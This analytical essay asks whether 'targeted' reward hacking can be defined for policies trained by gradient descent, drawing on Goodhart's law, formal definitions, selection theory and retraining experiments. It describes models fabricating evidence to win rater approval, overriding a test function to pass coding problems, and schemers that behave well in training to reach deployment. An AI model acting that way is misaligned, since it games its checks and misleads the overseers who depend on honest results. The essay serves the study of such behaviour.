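# Is "targeted" exploitation of an evaluator well defined for a policy trained by gradient descent?

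## Evaluators, flaws and what it means to exploit them

In reinforcement learning, a machine-learning model produces outputs, an *evaluator* scores them, and gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers use it to turn language models that have already learned to predict text into assistants that answer questions or write code. Researchers call the trained model a *policy* when they view it as a rule that gives a probability to each possible output for each input. The evaluator can be a suite of software tests, a human rater, a second language model acting as judge, or a *reward model*, which is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

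Evaluators make mistakes, some of them systematic. A *flaw* is a class of outputs that the evaluator scores higher than its designers would want. An *exploit* is a behavior that scores well because of a flaw, whatever produced the behavior. Training on a flawed score pushes a policy toward the flaw whether or not anything in the policy concerns the evaluator, so the exploit alone doesn't show which is the case. People often call exploits gaming or cheating, which suggests a purpose the policy may not have. If nothing in the policy concerns the evaluator, the exploitation is *incidental*. *Targeted* exploitation would be aimed at the flaw. It is hard to say what "aimed at" means for a policy trained by gradient descent, but we need a definition before we can decide whether a known exploit is targeted.

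### An evaluator that over-rewards confidence

Suppose a company trains a model to answer factual questions and uses a language model as judge. The designers want flat statements when the model is right and hedged ones when it may be wrong. The judge gives too much credit for sounding sure. With invented numbers:

| Answer | Score the designers intend | Score the judge gives |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stated flatly | 10 | 10 |
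| Right, hedged | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong, hedged | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong, stated flatly | 0 | 7 |

Let p be the chance that the model has the right answer to a question. Under the intended standard, a flat answer earns 10p on average and a hedged one earns 4 + 4p, so the model should answer flatly only when p is above two thirds. The judge instead gives an average of 7 + 3p for a flat answer and 3 + 3p for a hedged one, so the flat answer scores four points higher at every value of p. Training on these scores therefore always favors flat answers, which are exploits when p is below two thirds. This calculation doesn't use any information the policy might have about the judge.

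Real reward models behave much like this judge. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer and comparing the scores with and without it. The paper took the ranking in the designers' column above as correct. One of the five models led RewardBench2, a public benchmark for reward models, at the time. On multiple-choice versions of grade-school math problems, it scored a wrong answer higher with the hedge than without it in only 0.7% of pairs, and scored a hedged *correct* answer above an unhedged wrong one in only 26.5%. On average across the five models and four question sets, hedging the correct answer made the models rank it above a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often.

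Those measurements cover evaluators only, not policies. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) recounts a finding by Wen and colleagues that models trained on human feedback learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it fabricated and some cherry-picked. Human approval rose while correctness barely changed. The arithmetic above would produce the same behavior if made-up evidence happened to score well, so the behavior's close fit to the weaknesses of human raters does not by itself show that the models targeted them.

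### Goodhart's law, with and without an agent

This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms. In its setup, a regulator has a goal but can observe only a proxy for it, a metric, and favors states of the world where the metric is high.

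In the *regressional* variant, the metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest scores also favors noise that happens to be high. This happens with any inexact metric. In the *extremal* variant, selection pushes the system into a region where the usual relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. In the *causal* variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks that relationship, as when a teacher raises test scores by altering them. In the *adversarial* variant, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's breaks it.

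The confident-answer judge fits the extremal variant. Among ordinary answers, confident ones may well be right more often, and a judge could correctly learn that association. Training then makes the model sound confident about everything, including questions it can't answer, and the association fails. The damage can be severe even without an adversary. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved a theorem that involves optimization pressure but no agent. It shows that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure. Long tails favor what they call the strong form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure harms the goal, rather than the weak form, in which it is merely useless.

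The adversarial variant is a different kind of thing, because it can't get started without an agent that already has a goal. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models the agent sees which metric the regulator has chosen and then selects a metric of its own, so as to turn the regulator's selection to its own ends. Another takes its name from a story about colonial India, where the authorities supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. Here the regulator changes the agent's goal with an incentive, which the two authors write as

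G_A,after = G_A,before + M

where M is the regulator's metric. Even in this case, where the incentive does most of the work, there is a term for what the agent wanted before the bounty came along.

It is hard to say what that term would be for a trained policy. On one reading, the developers are the regulator, training is how they select, and the policy is the state they select. The exploit is then regressional or extremal, and calling the policy an adversary is a metaphor. On another reading, the policy is an agent responding to incentives, and the training reward is its bounty. But the breeders wanted money before anyone offered a bounty, and it is much less clear what a network wanted before training, if "wanted" applies. It is even less clear when the network is a language model that can already imitate all sorts of goal-directed people.

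Examining the exploit more closely won't decide between the readings. Manheim and Garrabrant note in passing that their example of altered test scores counts as causal Goodhart only if the teacher is the regulator, and that a teacher who is an agent would be a separate case. The altered scores are the same either way. The cases differ in who alters the scores and with what goal, which is the open question for a policy.

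### What the formal definition leaves out

One might hope that a mathematical definition of reward hacking would do better. The simplest approach writes the flaw as a gap. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) the gap is

Δ(s, a) = R̂(s, a) − R*(s, a)

where R* is the true reward for taking action a in situation s, and R̂ is the proxy reward that drives training. Reward hacking occurs, on this definition, when for some pair (s, a) the proxy is far above the true reward. That makes hacking a fact about two reward functions, and it can hold before anyone has trained a policy at all. The subtraction also needs a common scale. Reward models don't share one: on the same benchmark, the average score for the better answers ran from 0.41 to 18.06 across the five models that Fein and colleagues tested.

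Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, get around the problem of scale by comparing rankings of policies. They fix an environment and a set of policies Π, and write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under reward function R₁ (with later rewards discounted), and J₂(π) for the same under R₂. The pair R₁, R₂ is *hackable* if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

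J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A pair of rewards is hackable if some change of policy increases one and decreases the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, all of which matter equally to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because no plan that scores higher on it cleans fewer rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. The judge is hackable by the same test. Suppose the model gets half of a set of questions right 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. A policy that always answers without hedging averages 8.8 from the judge and 6.0 by the intended standard, while a policy that hedges on the harder half averages 6.8 from the judge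 and 7.1 by the intended standard.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if Π includes every stochastic policy, nearly all pairs of rewards are hackable. The only exceptions are pairs in which both rewards rank all policies in the same order or one reward scores all policies equally. So we learn very little about a policy from the fact that it was trained on a hackable proxy.

The definition also does not distinguish targeted from incidental exploitation, because it depends on a policy only through its *visit counts*, a tally of how often the policy can be expected to take each action in each situation. J is the sum of those counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Suppose one policy bluffs out of habit and another bluffs after working out what the judge rewards. If they give the same answers to the same questions, they have the same visit counts and therefore the same J under every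 reward function. Skalse and colleagues also make no assumption about the path that training takes from one policy to the next, so the definition leaves out the history of the exploit as well as its mechanism. Both omissions are sensible for their purpose, which is to ask when a proxy is safe to optimize.

It also doesn't help to reserve "targeted" for tampering, in which a system corrupts the process that generates its reward instead of merely scoring well by it. Skalse and colleagues consider this distinction imprecise, because a reward function could in principle forbid every form of tampering whose effects show up in the state of the environment.

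### Two things that people call reward hacking

Part of the trouble is that people use "reward hacking" for two different phenomena, which the blog post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates. In *misspecified-reward exploitation*, a model comes to earn high training reward through a strategy that its developers would have preferred not to reward. This is a relation between the model checkpoint M (a copy saved at one point in training), the reward R that it trained on, and the intended reward R′, so nobody can diagnose it from the model's behavior alone. In *task gaming*, a model cheats on a task given in its prompt, and a reader can see this from the task and the answer without knowing anything about the training.

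DeepMind's older definition of specification gaming (2020) covers both. It includes any behavior that satisfies the literal objective but misses the intended outcome, such as a student copying homework. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) makes a distinction similar to the blog post's, between exploiting a flawed reward in training and gaming a specification in deployment. One of its deployment examples is a model doing data entry that makes up an answer for a missing item when it should have reported that the item was missing.

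OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a clear case of a model exploiting a misspecified reward without gaming its task. After the launch of GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for training a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. Nobody had intended this. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet creature words rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. Because mentioning a goblin in a metaphor doesn't cheat on the user's task, someone who saw only the answers could call the habit odd but couldn't know that it exploited anything.

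Task gaming also happens without a misspecified reward. The blog post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* cites an experiment that produced a model that hard-codes its solutions to get past faulty test cases, although the outcome labels in its training were perfect. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes related work in which fine-tuning on many low-stakes examples of hacks made models hack in new settings. The blog post rejects the objection that every training process has an implicit reward, so some reward must have been wrong. It reasonably considers this unhelpfully broad, since any undesired behavior would then count as misspecified-reward exploitation by definition.

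Gaming a task and exploiting the training evaluator often coincide, most commonly when a model trains on coding problems with weak tests and learns to beat the tests. They also coincide in a policy that pursues reward for its own sake, a possibility that needs separate experiments. Outside those cases, inferring one from the other is a mistake. A model that cheats at chess when told to win has gamed a task, but its training may never have rewarded cheating.

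Neither label amounts to "targeted". The goblin habit is a very good candidate for incidental exploitation. Task gaming looks like a better candidate for targeted exploitation, since the policy is at least given the task. But a policy that hard-codes the expected outputs may be responding to these particular tests, or it may be repeating a routine it would run on any similar-looking problem.

### What the claim has to specify

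The claim "this exploit is targeted" is incomplete without a specified policy, evaluator, flaw and set of inputs, because changing any one of these can change whether the claim is true.

Related models can exploit evaluators at very different rates. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison between the language model DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a variant trained with reinforcement learning. On one benchmark of reward hacking with software tools, the exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. These rates come from one model family and one set of tasks, so they don't support a general law about reinforcement learning, but they are a good reason to name the checkpoint as well as the product.

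There may be three evaluators. One assigned the scores in training. Another may appear in the prompt, as a set of visible tests or a description of who will grade the answer. The third is the one the policy believes is grading it, if it has such beliefs, and they could be wrong. Suppose the model that learned to bluff for the lenient judge now gets a prompt that describes a strict examiner who deducts marks for false confidence, and it bluffs anyway. Its behavior still exploits the evaluator from training, but it doesn't exploit the examiner in the prompt, who would deduct marks for it.

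Naming the flaw matters because an evaluator can have several flaws that favor the same answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that reward models can rely on several correlated features that each carry some signal about quality, and known biases include overconfidence, agreement with the user and the position of an answer in a list. A short, flat reply that agrees with the user could score higher because of more than one of them. A length bias can also favor longer answers in one evaluator and shorter answers in another. Fein and colleagues measured how often each reward model scored a correct math solution above an incorrect one, then repeated the test with a padded version of the correct solution. Padding raised the rate from 49.5% to 83.7% for an older model, but lowered it from 81.2% to 56.2% for a newer one trained with the aim of removing the preference for length. Exploiting a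 length bias would therefore mean writing more for the older model and less for the newer one.

An evaluator's flaw can depend on the input. The benchmark leader among the five reward models ranked a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one in 26.5% of the math pairs, but in 66.8% of the pairs from PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions. Another of the five scored hedged wrong answers above unhedged wrong ones most of the time on PlausibleQA, but hardly ever on math. A policy that bluffs on both kinds of question may therefore be exploiting a flaw on only one of them. Behavior can be just as uneven across inputs. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

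*EvalSafetyGap* lists further details that a defensible report of reward hacking should state, including the number of independent runs, the rule for classifying an output as an exploit, whether the model could inspect the tests or the scoring code, and whether the behavior persists after the loophole is closed.

With the blanks filled in, a claim might run: this checkpoint answers flatly, on math questions that it usually gets wrong, *because* the reward model from its training over-scores flat wrong answers. The remaining ambiguity is in "because". It can carry four meanings, listed here in the order in which to test them:

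1. The flaw shaped the policy: the training reward that the flaw gave out changed the parameters toward the exploit.
2. The policy is evaluator-sensitive: with its parameters fixed, or after an edit to its beliefs alone, it behaves differently when its information about the evaluator differs.
3. The policy has an internal model of the evaluator: some internal state carries information about what the evaluator rewards, and the policy uses it in choosing outputs.
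4. The exploit is a means to the score: the policy produces it because it leads to a high score, and would drop it if the score were assured without it.

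## How training against a fixed evaluator blurs incidental and targeted exploitation

Gradient descent can teach exploits even to policies that are far too simple to aim at anything, which makes the four meanings of "because" harder to tell apart. The arithmetic for such a policy is short enough to do in full.

### How much of an update comes from the flaw

With the gap Δ from the earlier definition as the evaluator's error, the score of an answer y is

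R̂(y) = R*(y) + Δ(y)

Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to raise the average score

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) R̂(y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers and π_θ(y) is the probability that the policy gives to y. *Policy-gradient* methods change the parameters in the direction that raises J fastest, which is

∇J = Σ π_θ(y) R̂(y) ∇log π_θ(y)

Replacing R̂ with its two parts splits the update in two:

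∇J = Σ π_θ(y) R*(y) ∇log π_θ(y) + Σ π_θ(y) Δ(y) ∇log π_θ(y)

A perfect evaluator would produce only the sum that contains R*. The sum that contains Δ is the flaw's contribution, and Δ enters it only as a number attached to each answer. (Practical algorithms estimate these sums from sampled answers, and some rescale the scores in ways that make the split inexact.)

Now take one question with three possible answers: a correct one, a plainly wrong one, and one that is wrong but confident, which the judge over-scores by 1.2. The policy has one adjustable number per answer, called a *logit*, and turns the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

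π_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

All three logits start at zero, so each answer has a probability of 1/3. For this policy, a gradient step of size one adds π_i(R̂_i − R̄) to logit i, where R̄ is the average score, which starts at about 0.73.

| Answer | Intended reward | Error | Update from intended reward | Update from error | Total update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | +0.222 | −0.133 | +0.089 |
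| Plainly wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.111 | −0.133 | −0.244 |
| Wrong but confident | 0 | +1.2 | −0.111 | +0.267 | +0.156 |

On the intended reward alone, the confident wrong answer would have become less likely. With the error, its probability increases the most of the three. If training continues with steps of the same size, the correct answer rises from 33% to 37% in two steps, then declines. After sixteen steps, the confident wrong answer has about 80% of the probability and the correct answer has 17%. With enough further training, the confident wrong answer approaches 100%.

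The answer that training converges on depends on the size of the error. With an error of 0.8, the confident wrong answer would score below the correct one, and training would converge on the correct answer. The confident wrong answer's logit would still rise by 0.067 at the first step, so an early checkpoint would bluff more than the untrained policy, although a late one would hardly ever bluff.

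This policy consists of three numbers. It has no model of the judge and receives no input that could give it information about one. Its exploit is clearly incidental, even though the judge's flaw shaped the policy.

### Exploitation without training

Exploitation doesn't require training. Suppose a company leaves the policy at 1/3 for each answer, draws four answers from it, and shows the user the one the judge scores highest. The user sees the confident wrong answer whenever it is among the four, which has probability 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%. The user sees the correct answer 18.5% of the time.

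These rates are nearly the same as those after sixteen steps of training, although no parameter has changed. A user who saw only the chosen answers could hardly tell the two systems apart. But the trained policy has the exploit in its parameters, so it will keep bluffing after the company switches off the judge, whereas the untrained policy will go back to bluffing a third of the time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the general pattern Goodhart's curse. According to *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, an optimizer that is neutral about errors will still "implicitly seek out" places where its proxy is too high. In one example, a decision maker has ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value are typically off by about $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates are typically off by about $100.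 Choosing the action with the highest estimate picks one of the bad five about nine times in ten, because their errors are bigger. The entry counts gradient ascent as this kind of search, even though gradient ascent never lists the options.

If that is enough for "seeking out" errors, then gradient descent, best-of-four sampling and sealed-bid auctions all do it. The error term in the gradient already explains why a trained policy exploits a flaw, and adding that the policy was aiming at the flaw doesn't improve any prediction about its behavior in training. So it seems that either every policy trained on a flawed score targets the flaw or none does, and in both cases the word "targeted" is useless for sorting exploits.

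### Selected for confidence, or for fooling the judge?

Philosophers of biology have argued for decades about a very similar problem with natural selection. Elliott Sober introduced the main distinction in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) and restated it in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). There is selection *of* a trait when individuals with it have higher average fitness than individuals without it. There is selection *for* a trait only when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better than those with the alternatives present in the population.

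The standard illustration is a sieve with round holes. All the round marbles in the batch happen to be red, and the square ones are some other color. Only red marbles get through, so there is selection of red marbles. But the sieve selects for roundness, since a green round marble would also have gotten through.

Throughout training, the confident wrong answer both sounds sure and fools this judge. Sober's test is to ask which of these properties causes the high score. Sounding sure does, because the judge responds to the wording. Fooling the judge doesn't, because it just consists in being wrong and getting a high score. So there was selection for confidence but only selection of judge-fooling, which makes the exploit look incidental.

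But Sober's test also applies to whatever inside a policy produces the answer. Suppose a policy contains a mechanism that predicts what the judge will score highly and then writes that. The prediction causes the confident wording, which causes the score, so training could select for the predicting mechanism as well. Under Sober's definition, whether it does depends on the alternatives. In gradient descent, these are policies with slightly different parameters, not a population of rival networks. If a plain habit of sounding sure earns the same scores as the predictor, the scores don't favor either one.

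Another tradition defines function by selection history. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Pumping blood is the heart's function because it explains why hearts exist, which their thumping noise does not. Ruth Millikan later built a theory of biological and mental purposes on a related idea, that a thing's function depends on what its ancestors did that caused them to be copied.

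By this standard, confident wording in a trained policy has the function of winning points from the judge, because winning points explains why the wording is there. This gives "targeted" a clear but far too broad meaning. It covers every exploit that training has installed, including the one in the policy with three logits, so calling an exploit targeted means only that the flaw shaped the policy. Bluffs from the untrained policy in the best-of-four system don't have this function, because that policy was never trained on the judge's scores.

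It is also unclear whether history can fix one function rather than another. Fodor's *Against Darwinism* makes this objection using the example of frogs that snap at flies. Where all the small black things in the air are flies, a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black things catch the same meals, so selection favors neither. They would catch different things only in a place where most of the small black things were something else, such as pellets. But natural selection works on what actually happens, and the frogs in this example never encountered pellets.

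Applied to the judge, the objection is that "sound sure" and "please this judge" always favored the same answers in training, so the training history can't make one of them the policy's aim. Fodor thinks only a mind that does the selecting, or a set of laws about which traits raise fitness, could settle such a question. His example of a selecting mind is a grandmother who breeds zinnias for market. She selects them for their price, even if the best-selling flowers always have elaborate roots, because price is what she has in mind. Natural selection has no mind, and Fodor denies that there are any such laws.

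Training does have a counterpart to the grandmother, since developers choose the evaluator for a purpose. They want correct answers, so by the grandmother's standard they select for correctness and get the exploit without selecting for it. But their intentions don't show whether anything in the policy is about the evaluator, which is the question here.

Sober replies that Fodor has already given up his main premise in the case of the sieve. Fodor accepts that the sieve's structure settles what it selects for, because it can let only round things through. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature can't do the same. Fodor also looks for laws such as "being big is fitter than being small" and rightly finds none. Sober points out that these leave out the environment, and that biology has plenty of usable generalizations that include it, such as Ronald Fisher's model of when there will be selection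 for producing equal numbers of sons and daughters.

This reply works even better for training than for evolution. "Longer answers win" is false as a general law of reward models, because the five models that Fein and colleagues tested scored length differently, but it can still be true of a particular reward model. Researchers can also give a judge pairs of answers that never occurred in training, as Fein and colleagues did with their hedges, whereas the pond full of pellets has to be imagined. Such tests can show whether a judge selects for confidence or for brevity.

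*On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution*, an exchange with Fodor, replies more bluntly that a trait that accompanies a useful one is no problem for a Darwinian, or for a follower of B. F. Skinner's theory of learning by reinforcement, because reproductive success can favor one trait without favoring the other. This seems right for features of answers, but it doesn't help with two mechanisms inside a policy that always produce the same answer, because the judge evaluates only the answer. Artiga (2011) reports in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* that the same indeterminacy is a major objection to theories that ground the content of thoughts in selection. The most common defense, which relies on Sober's distinction, has come under serious attack.

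### Whether reward becomes the goal

AI safety researchers have had a similar argument about reward in general, rather than the flaws in it. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we shouldn't expect a policy trained on reward to end up pursuing reward. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, the kind in the worked example. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

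Turner claims that reward strengthens whatever in the policy produced the rewarded action. In one example, a person presses a button that delivers reward each time a robot puts trash in a can. At that moment the robot's network is presumably processing the trash and the can, so the update strengthens computations that recognize trash and put it away. If the robot later finds out about the button, it has no particular reason to press it, because training never strengthened any computations about the button. If the trash were in a blue room, nobody would expect the robot to develop the goal of being near blue walls, and Turner asks why reward should be different.

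Turner agrees that training selects for agents that get high reward, but points out that it selects equally strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce animals that pursue genetic fitness as such. Fodor raises the same problem, but Turner draws a more modest conclusion from it. He denies that selection for reward shows that a policy aims at reward, but he doesn't deny that the policy has one aim rather than another.

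Critics in the comments under the essay argued that this underrates the influence of the score. In practice, reward and task completion never coincide exactly, because evaluators make mistakes. A policy that understands the world well can therefore almost always score a little higher by working out which action will earn the most reward than by simply doing the task. Gradient descent favors whatever scores higher, so over time it should favor policies that reason about reward. The critics also thought humans were weak evidence for Turner's view, since a lot more than reward learning seems to go on in a human brain. Turner replied that a higher score may be a reason to expect an outcome, but it doesn't explain how training would produce it.

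The critics are right that a flawed judge puts honest policies at a disadvantage. With the judge from the worked example, a policy that just tries to answer correctly scores 1 when it could have scored 1.2. But a policy that bluffs out of habit scores 1.2, the same as one that predicts what the judge rewards, so this judge gives prediction no advantage over habit. Prediction would have an advantage if the flaws varied from case to case, for example if some judges rewarded bluffing and others punished it. A single habit would then lose points in some cases, while a policy that worked out what each judge rewarded would not.

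The policy's starting point also matters. Turner allows that if a person is already thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be and then enjoys it, that way of thinking will be strengthened. He also wrote that he had not yet analyzed what changes when the policy begins as a language model. This is a big gap here, because a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about judges, graders and rewards before its first reward. If the model can already predict the judge, training doesn't have to build that ability from nothing.

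The choice of algorithm also matters. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Some algorithms have a built-in estimate of the reward each course of action would bring, and they use it to plan. Turner himself describes AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, as explicitly a reward maximizer, though he doesn't think it is relevant in practice.

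### Several motivations, one training record

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) puts these competing predictions into a single framework. Its basic unit is the *cognitive pattern*, a computation inside an AI that influences its behavior. A pattern gains influence when the behavior it leads to causes training to strengthen it. A *motivation* is a pattern that favors actions it predicts will lead to some outcome. The post presents this as a model of inputs and outputs, which doesn't imply that the network contains anything structured like a belief or a desire.

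A causal graph can show how strongly training will select for a motivation. In the post's example, a coding agent gets reward for passing test cases and for scoring well with a reward model. The reward determines which patterns get stronger, and those patterns then drive the agent's behavior after deployment. One places a motivation's goal X on the graph and checks whether actions that bring about X would also strengthen the pattern that produced them.

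Very different motivations pass this test. A *fitness-seeker* pursues reward or something else closely tied to being selected. A *schemer* pursues something that comes after selection, such as long-term power, and behaves well in training because it has to get through training first. A *kludge* is a collection of narrower drives, each of which works on part of the training data and can be as simple as a fixed verbal habit. In this basic version of the model, all three can earn the highest possible reward, although, according to the post, schemers may give up some influence when their long-term goals conflict with being selected.

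With the judge that over-rewards confidence, a fitness-seeker would bluff because bluffing scores well, a schemer would bluff to reach deployment, and a kludge would bluff because it has a drive to sound sure. The training record would be the same for all three, though only the kludge is a clear case of incidental exploitation. The motivation the developers wanted, to state things flatly only when they are probably right, scores lower than any of them. It could still have a lot of influence, because training doesn't push behavior all the way to the optimum.

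The model also includes a prior, which is everything besides reward that makes some patterns more likely than others. The post suggests that many current models finish training without picking up exploits that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. A single general motivation may take fewer parameters than a long list of special ones, which favors fitness-seekers and schemers. Speed favors kludges, because following a habit is quicker than working out what will score well. Variety in training also favors general motivations, since a kludge has no suitable habit for a new kind of task. But the post describes it as highly plausible that training offers so few kinds of incentive that a kludge does well enough.

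Training history is therefore evidence about a policy's motivations, though not conclusive evidence. A policy trained against a thousand judges with different flaws is more likely to be predicting its judge than one trained against a single judge. How much more likely depends on the prior, which nobody knows precisely. The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection affects its motivations, and that this reflection might be the main influence on them.

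The follow-up also explains why the distinction matters. A competent reward-seeker has reason to find creative new ways of getting reward when they become available, whereas a kludge that fits its training data is unlikely to pursue strategies without precedent in that data, even if the two cheated equally often in training.

### Two policies with the same scores

A small extension of the three-answer example shows that such differences can be real. Suppose that each prompt now describes the judge, and that the policy sets the logit of each answer to

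z = w_c · c + w_j · j

where c is 1 for the answer that sounds most sure, and j is 1 for the answer that the policy predicts the described judge will score highest. Otherwise they are 0. Training adjusts only the two weights, w_c and w_j. Every training prompt describes the lenient judge, so c and j are both 1 for the confident wrong answer and 0 for the other two.

Both weights start at zero, and the first update adds 0.156 to each. They stay equal from then on because c and j are always equal on this data, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. If the policy couldn't compute j, w_j would stay at zero. The training scores depend only on the sum of the two weights, so any split of the same total fits those scores equally well.

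A policy with w_c = 4 and w_j = 0 and a policy with w_c = 0 and w_j = 4 both give the confident wrong answer 96.5% of the time on every training prompt. When the prompt instead describes a strict judge who scores the correct answer highest, the first policy still gives the confident wrong answer 96.5% of the time, while the second gives it 1.8% of the time and usually gives the correct answer instead. On that same prompt, a policy with w_c = 2 and w_j = 2 gives each of these two answers about 47% of the time.

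Knowing that a policy was trained on a flawed score therefore isn't enough to determine whether its exploitation is incidental or targeted. Both policies have the same training history, and the same error term in the gradient could have produced either. But the policies still differ, because one uses the exploit regardless of who is judging and the other responds to who is judging. That was already true before anyone wrote the prompt about the strict judge. Retraining both from the start with a repaired judge would remove the exploit from both, so that experiment can show that the flaw shaped them, but not which policy is which.

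## Testing whether the flaw shaped the policy: retraining with a changed evaluator

A flaw in the evaluator shaped the policy if training the same starting model in the same way, but with an evaluator that lacked the flaw, would have produced a policy that exploited less. Developers can often test this by carrying out that second training run.

Let h(π) be the exploit rate of policy π, meaning the share of its answers to a fixed set of inputs that show the exploit. Let π(E, s) be the policy that results from training with evaluator E and random seed s, a number that fixes the chance events in training, such as which answers the model happens to sample. If E′ is the evaluator with the flaw repaired, then

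effect of the flaw = average over s of h(π(E, s)) − average over s of h(π(E′, s))

The flaw shaped the policy if this difference is positive. The rule for counting exploits has to be based on the answers themselves, because if an answer counted as an exploit only when the current evaluator over-scored it, repairing the evaluator would bring the rate to zero by definition.

A fair comparison needs a measurement of the starting model, to show whether it already exploited the flaw before training, and several seeds per evaluator, to show whether the difference between evaluators is larger than the variation between seeds. Repairing a flaw also makes reward scarcer, which is harder to control for. A policy that earns little reward changes little, so it might exploit less because it learned less of everything. Experimenters can check for this by comparing how well the two policies do the intended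 task. They can also move the flaw instead of repairing it, for example by making the judge over-reward hedging as much as it used to over-reward confidence. Reward then stays about as easy to get, so if the policy learns to overuse hedging instead of confidence, scarcity can't explain the change.

### A loophole in a coding environment

The blog post *Steering RL Training* describes an experiment close to this design. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on medium and hard Leetcode programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. In the version with the loophole, the model's code could replace the real run_tests() by defining its own, but the model was not told this. An answer counted as a hack if it passed the model's own function but failed the real tests.

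Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning with the loophole, it hacked in about 79%, averaged over three seeds. In another 14% it solved the problem correctly but defined a test function anyway. Training without the loophole left the rate at about 0%.

The two kinds of training also differed in their prompts, since the prompts without the loophole didn't mention an evaluation function. A further set of runs controlled for this by keeping both the loophole and the prompt. In effect, the experimenters repaired the evaluator by checking every answer against the real tests and giving hacks the same reward as ordinary wrong answers. Hacking stayed at about 0%, and these policies solved more problems than the ones trained without the loophole, so they hadn't simply learned less.

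A partial repair of the check shows why it matters to run several seeds. When the check was wrong on about 10% of answers, a hack earned 0.5 points nine times in ten and 3.5 points otherwise. Its average of 0.8 was still higher than the 0.5 that most wrong answers earned. The average hack rate across three runs was 15%, but only one of the three had taken up hacking during training. Anyone who ran a single seed could have concluded that the partial repair worked perfectly or that it hardly worked at all.

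Researchers can also start from a fairly sound judge and add a flaw. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed for doing this with language models that grade answers against a rubric, or list of criteria. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on imperfect evaluators, reports an experiment that injected eight biases into a judge. Policies exploited six of the eight, after 68 to 478 training steps, and took longer to exploit biases that were less related to the task. A retraining test that stopped after 60 steps would have shown no effect from any of them, so the result of such a test holds only for the length of training it used.

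A small change to the evaluator may also have no effect. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) used artificial environments small enough to compute the best policy directly. For each true reward, they made ten proxies by mixing it with another random reward in different proportions, then optimized against each proxy. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimized the proxy harder.

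Their geometric explanation is that the visit counts policies can achieve form a many-sided solid. The reward sets a direction, and the best policy is at the corner farthest in that direction. A slight change in the reward can leave the same corner farthest, but past some threshold another corner becomes farthest and the best policy switches to it. Halving a flaw can therefore leave the exploit fully in place or remove it completely.

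### Scoring the policy with other evaluators

Retraining a large model several times is expensive. A cheaper substitute is to keep the trained policy and score its answers with other evaluators, built with different random seeds or from different data. To see what this can detect, split the error of evaluator k into a part S that all evaluators of its kind share and a part I_k that is peculiar to it:

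R̂_k(y) = R*(y) + S(y) + I_k(y)

Training against evaluator 1 can raise the average of all three terms. If evaluator 2 then scores the same policy, the gains in R* and S carry over. The gain in I₁ doesn't, because evaluator 2 has its own peculiar errors and nothing in training pushed the policy toward them. With both evaluators on the same scale,

gain on evaluator 1 − gain on evaluator 2 ≈ gain in I₁

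A gain that doesn't carry over to the changed evaluator points to flaws found only in the training evaluator. The test can't detect exploits of S, the error both evaluators share, because S cancels out.

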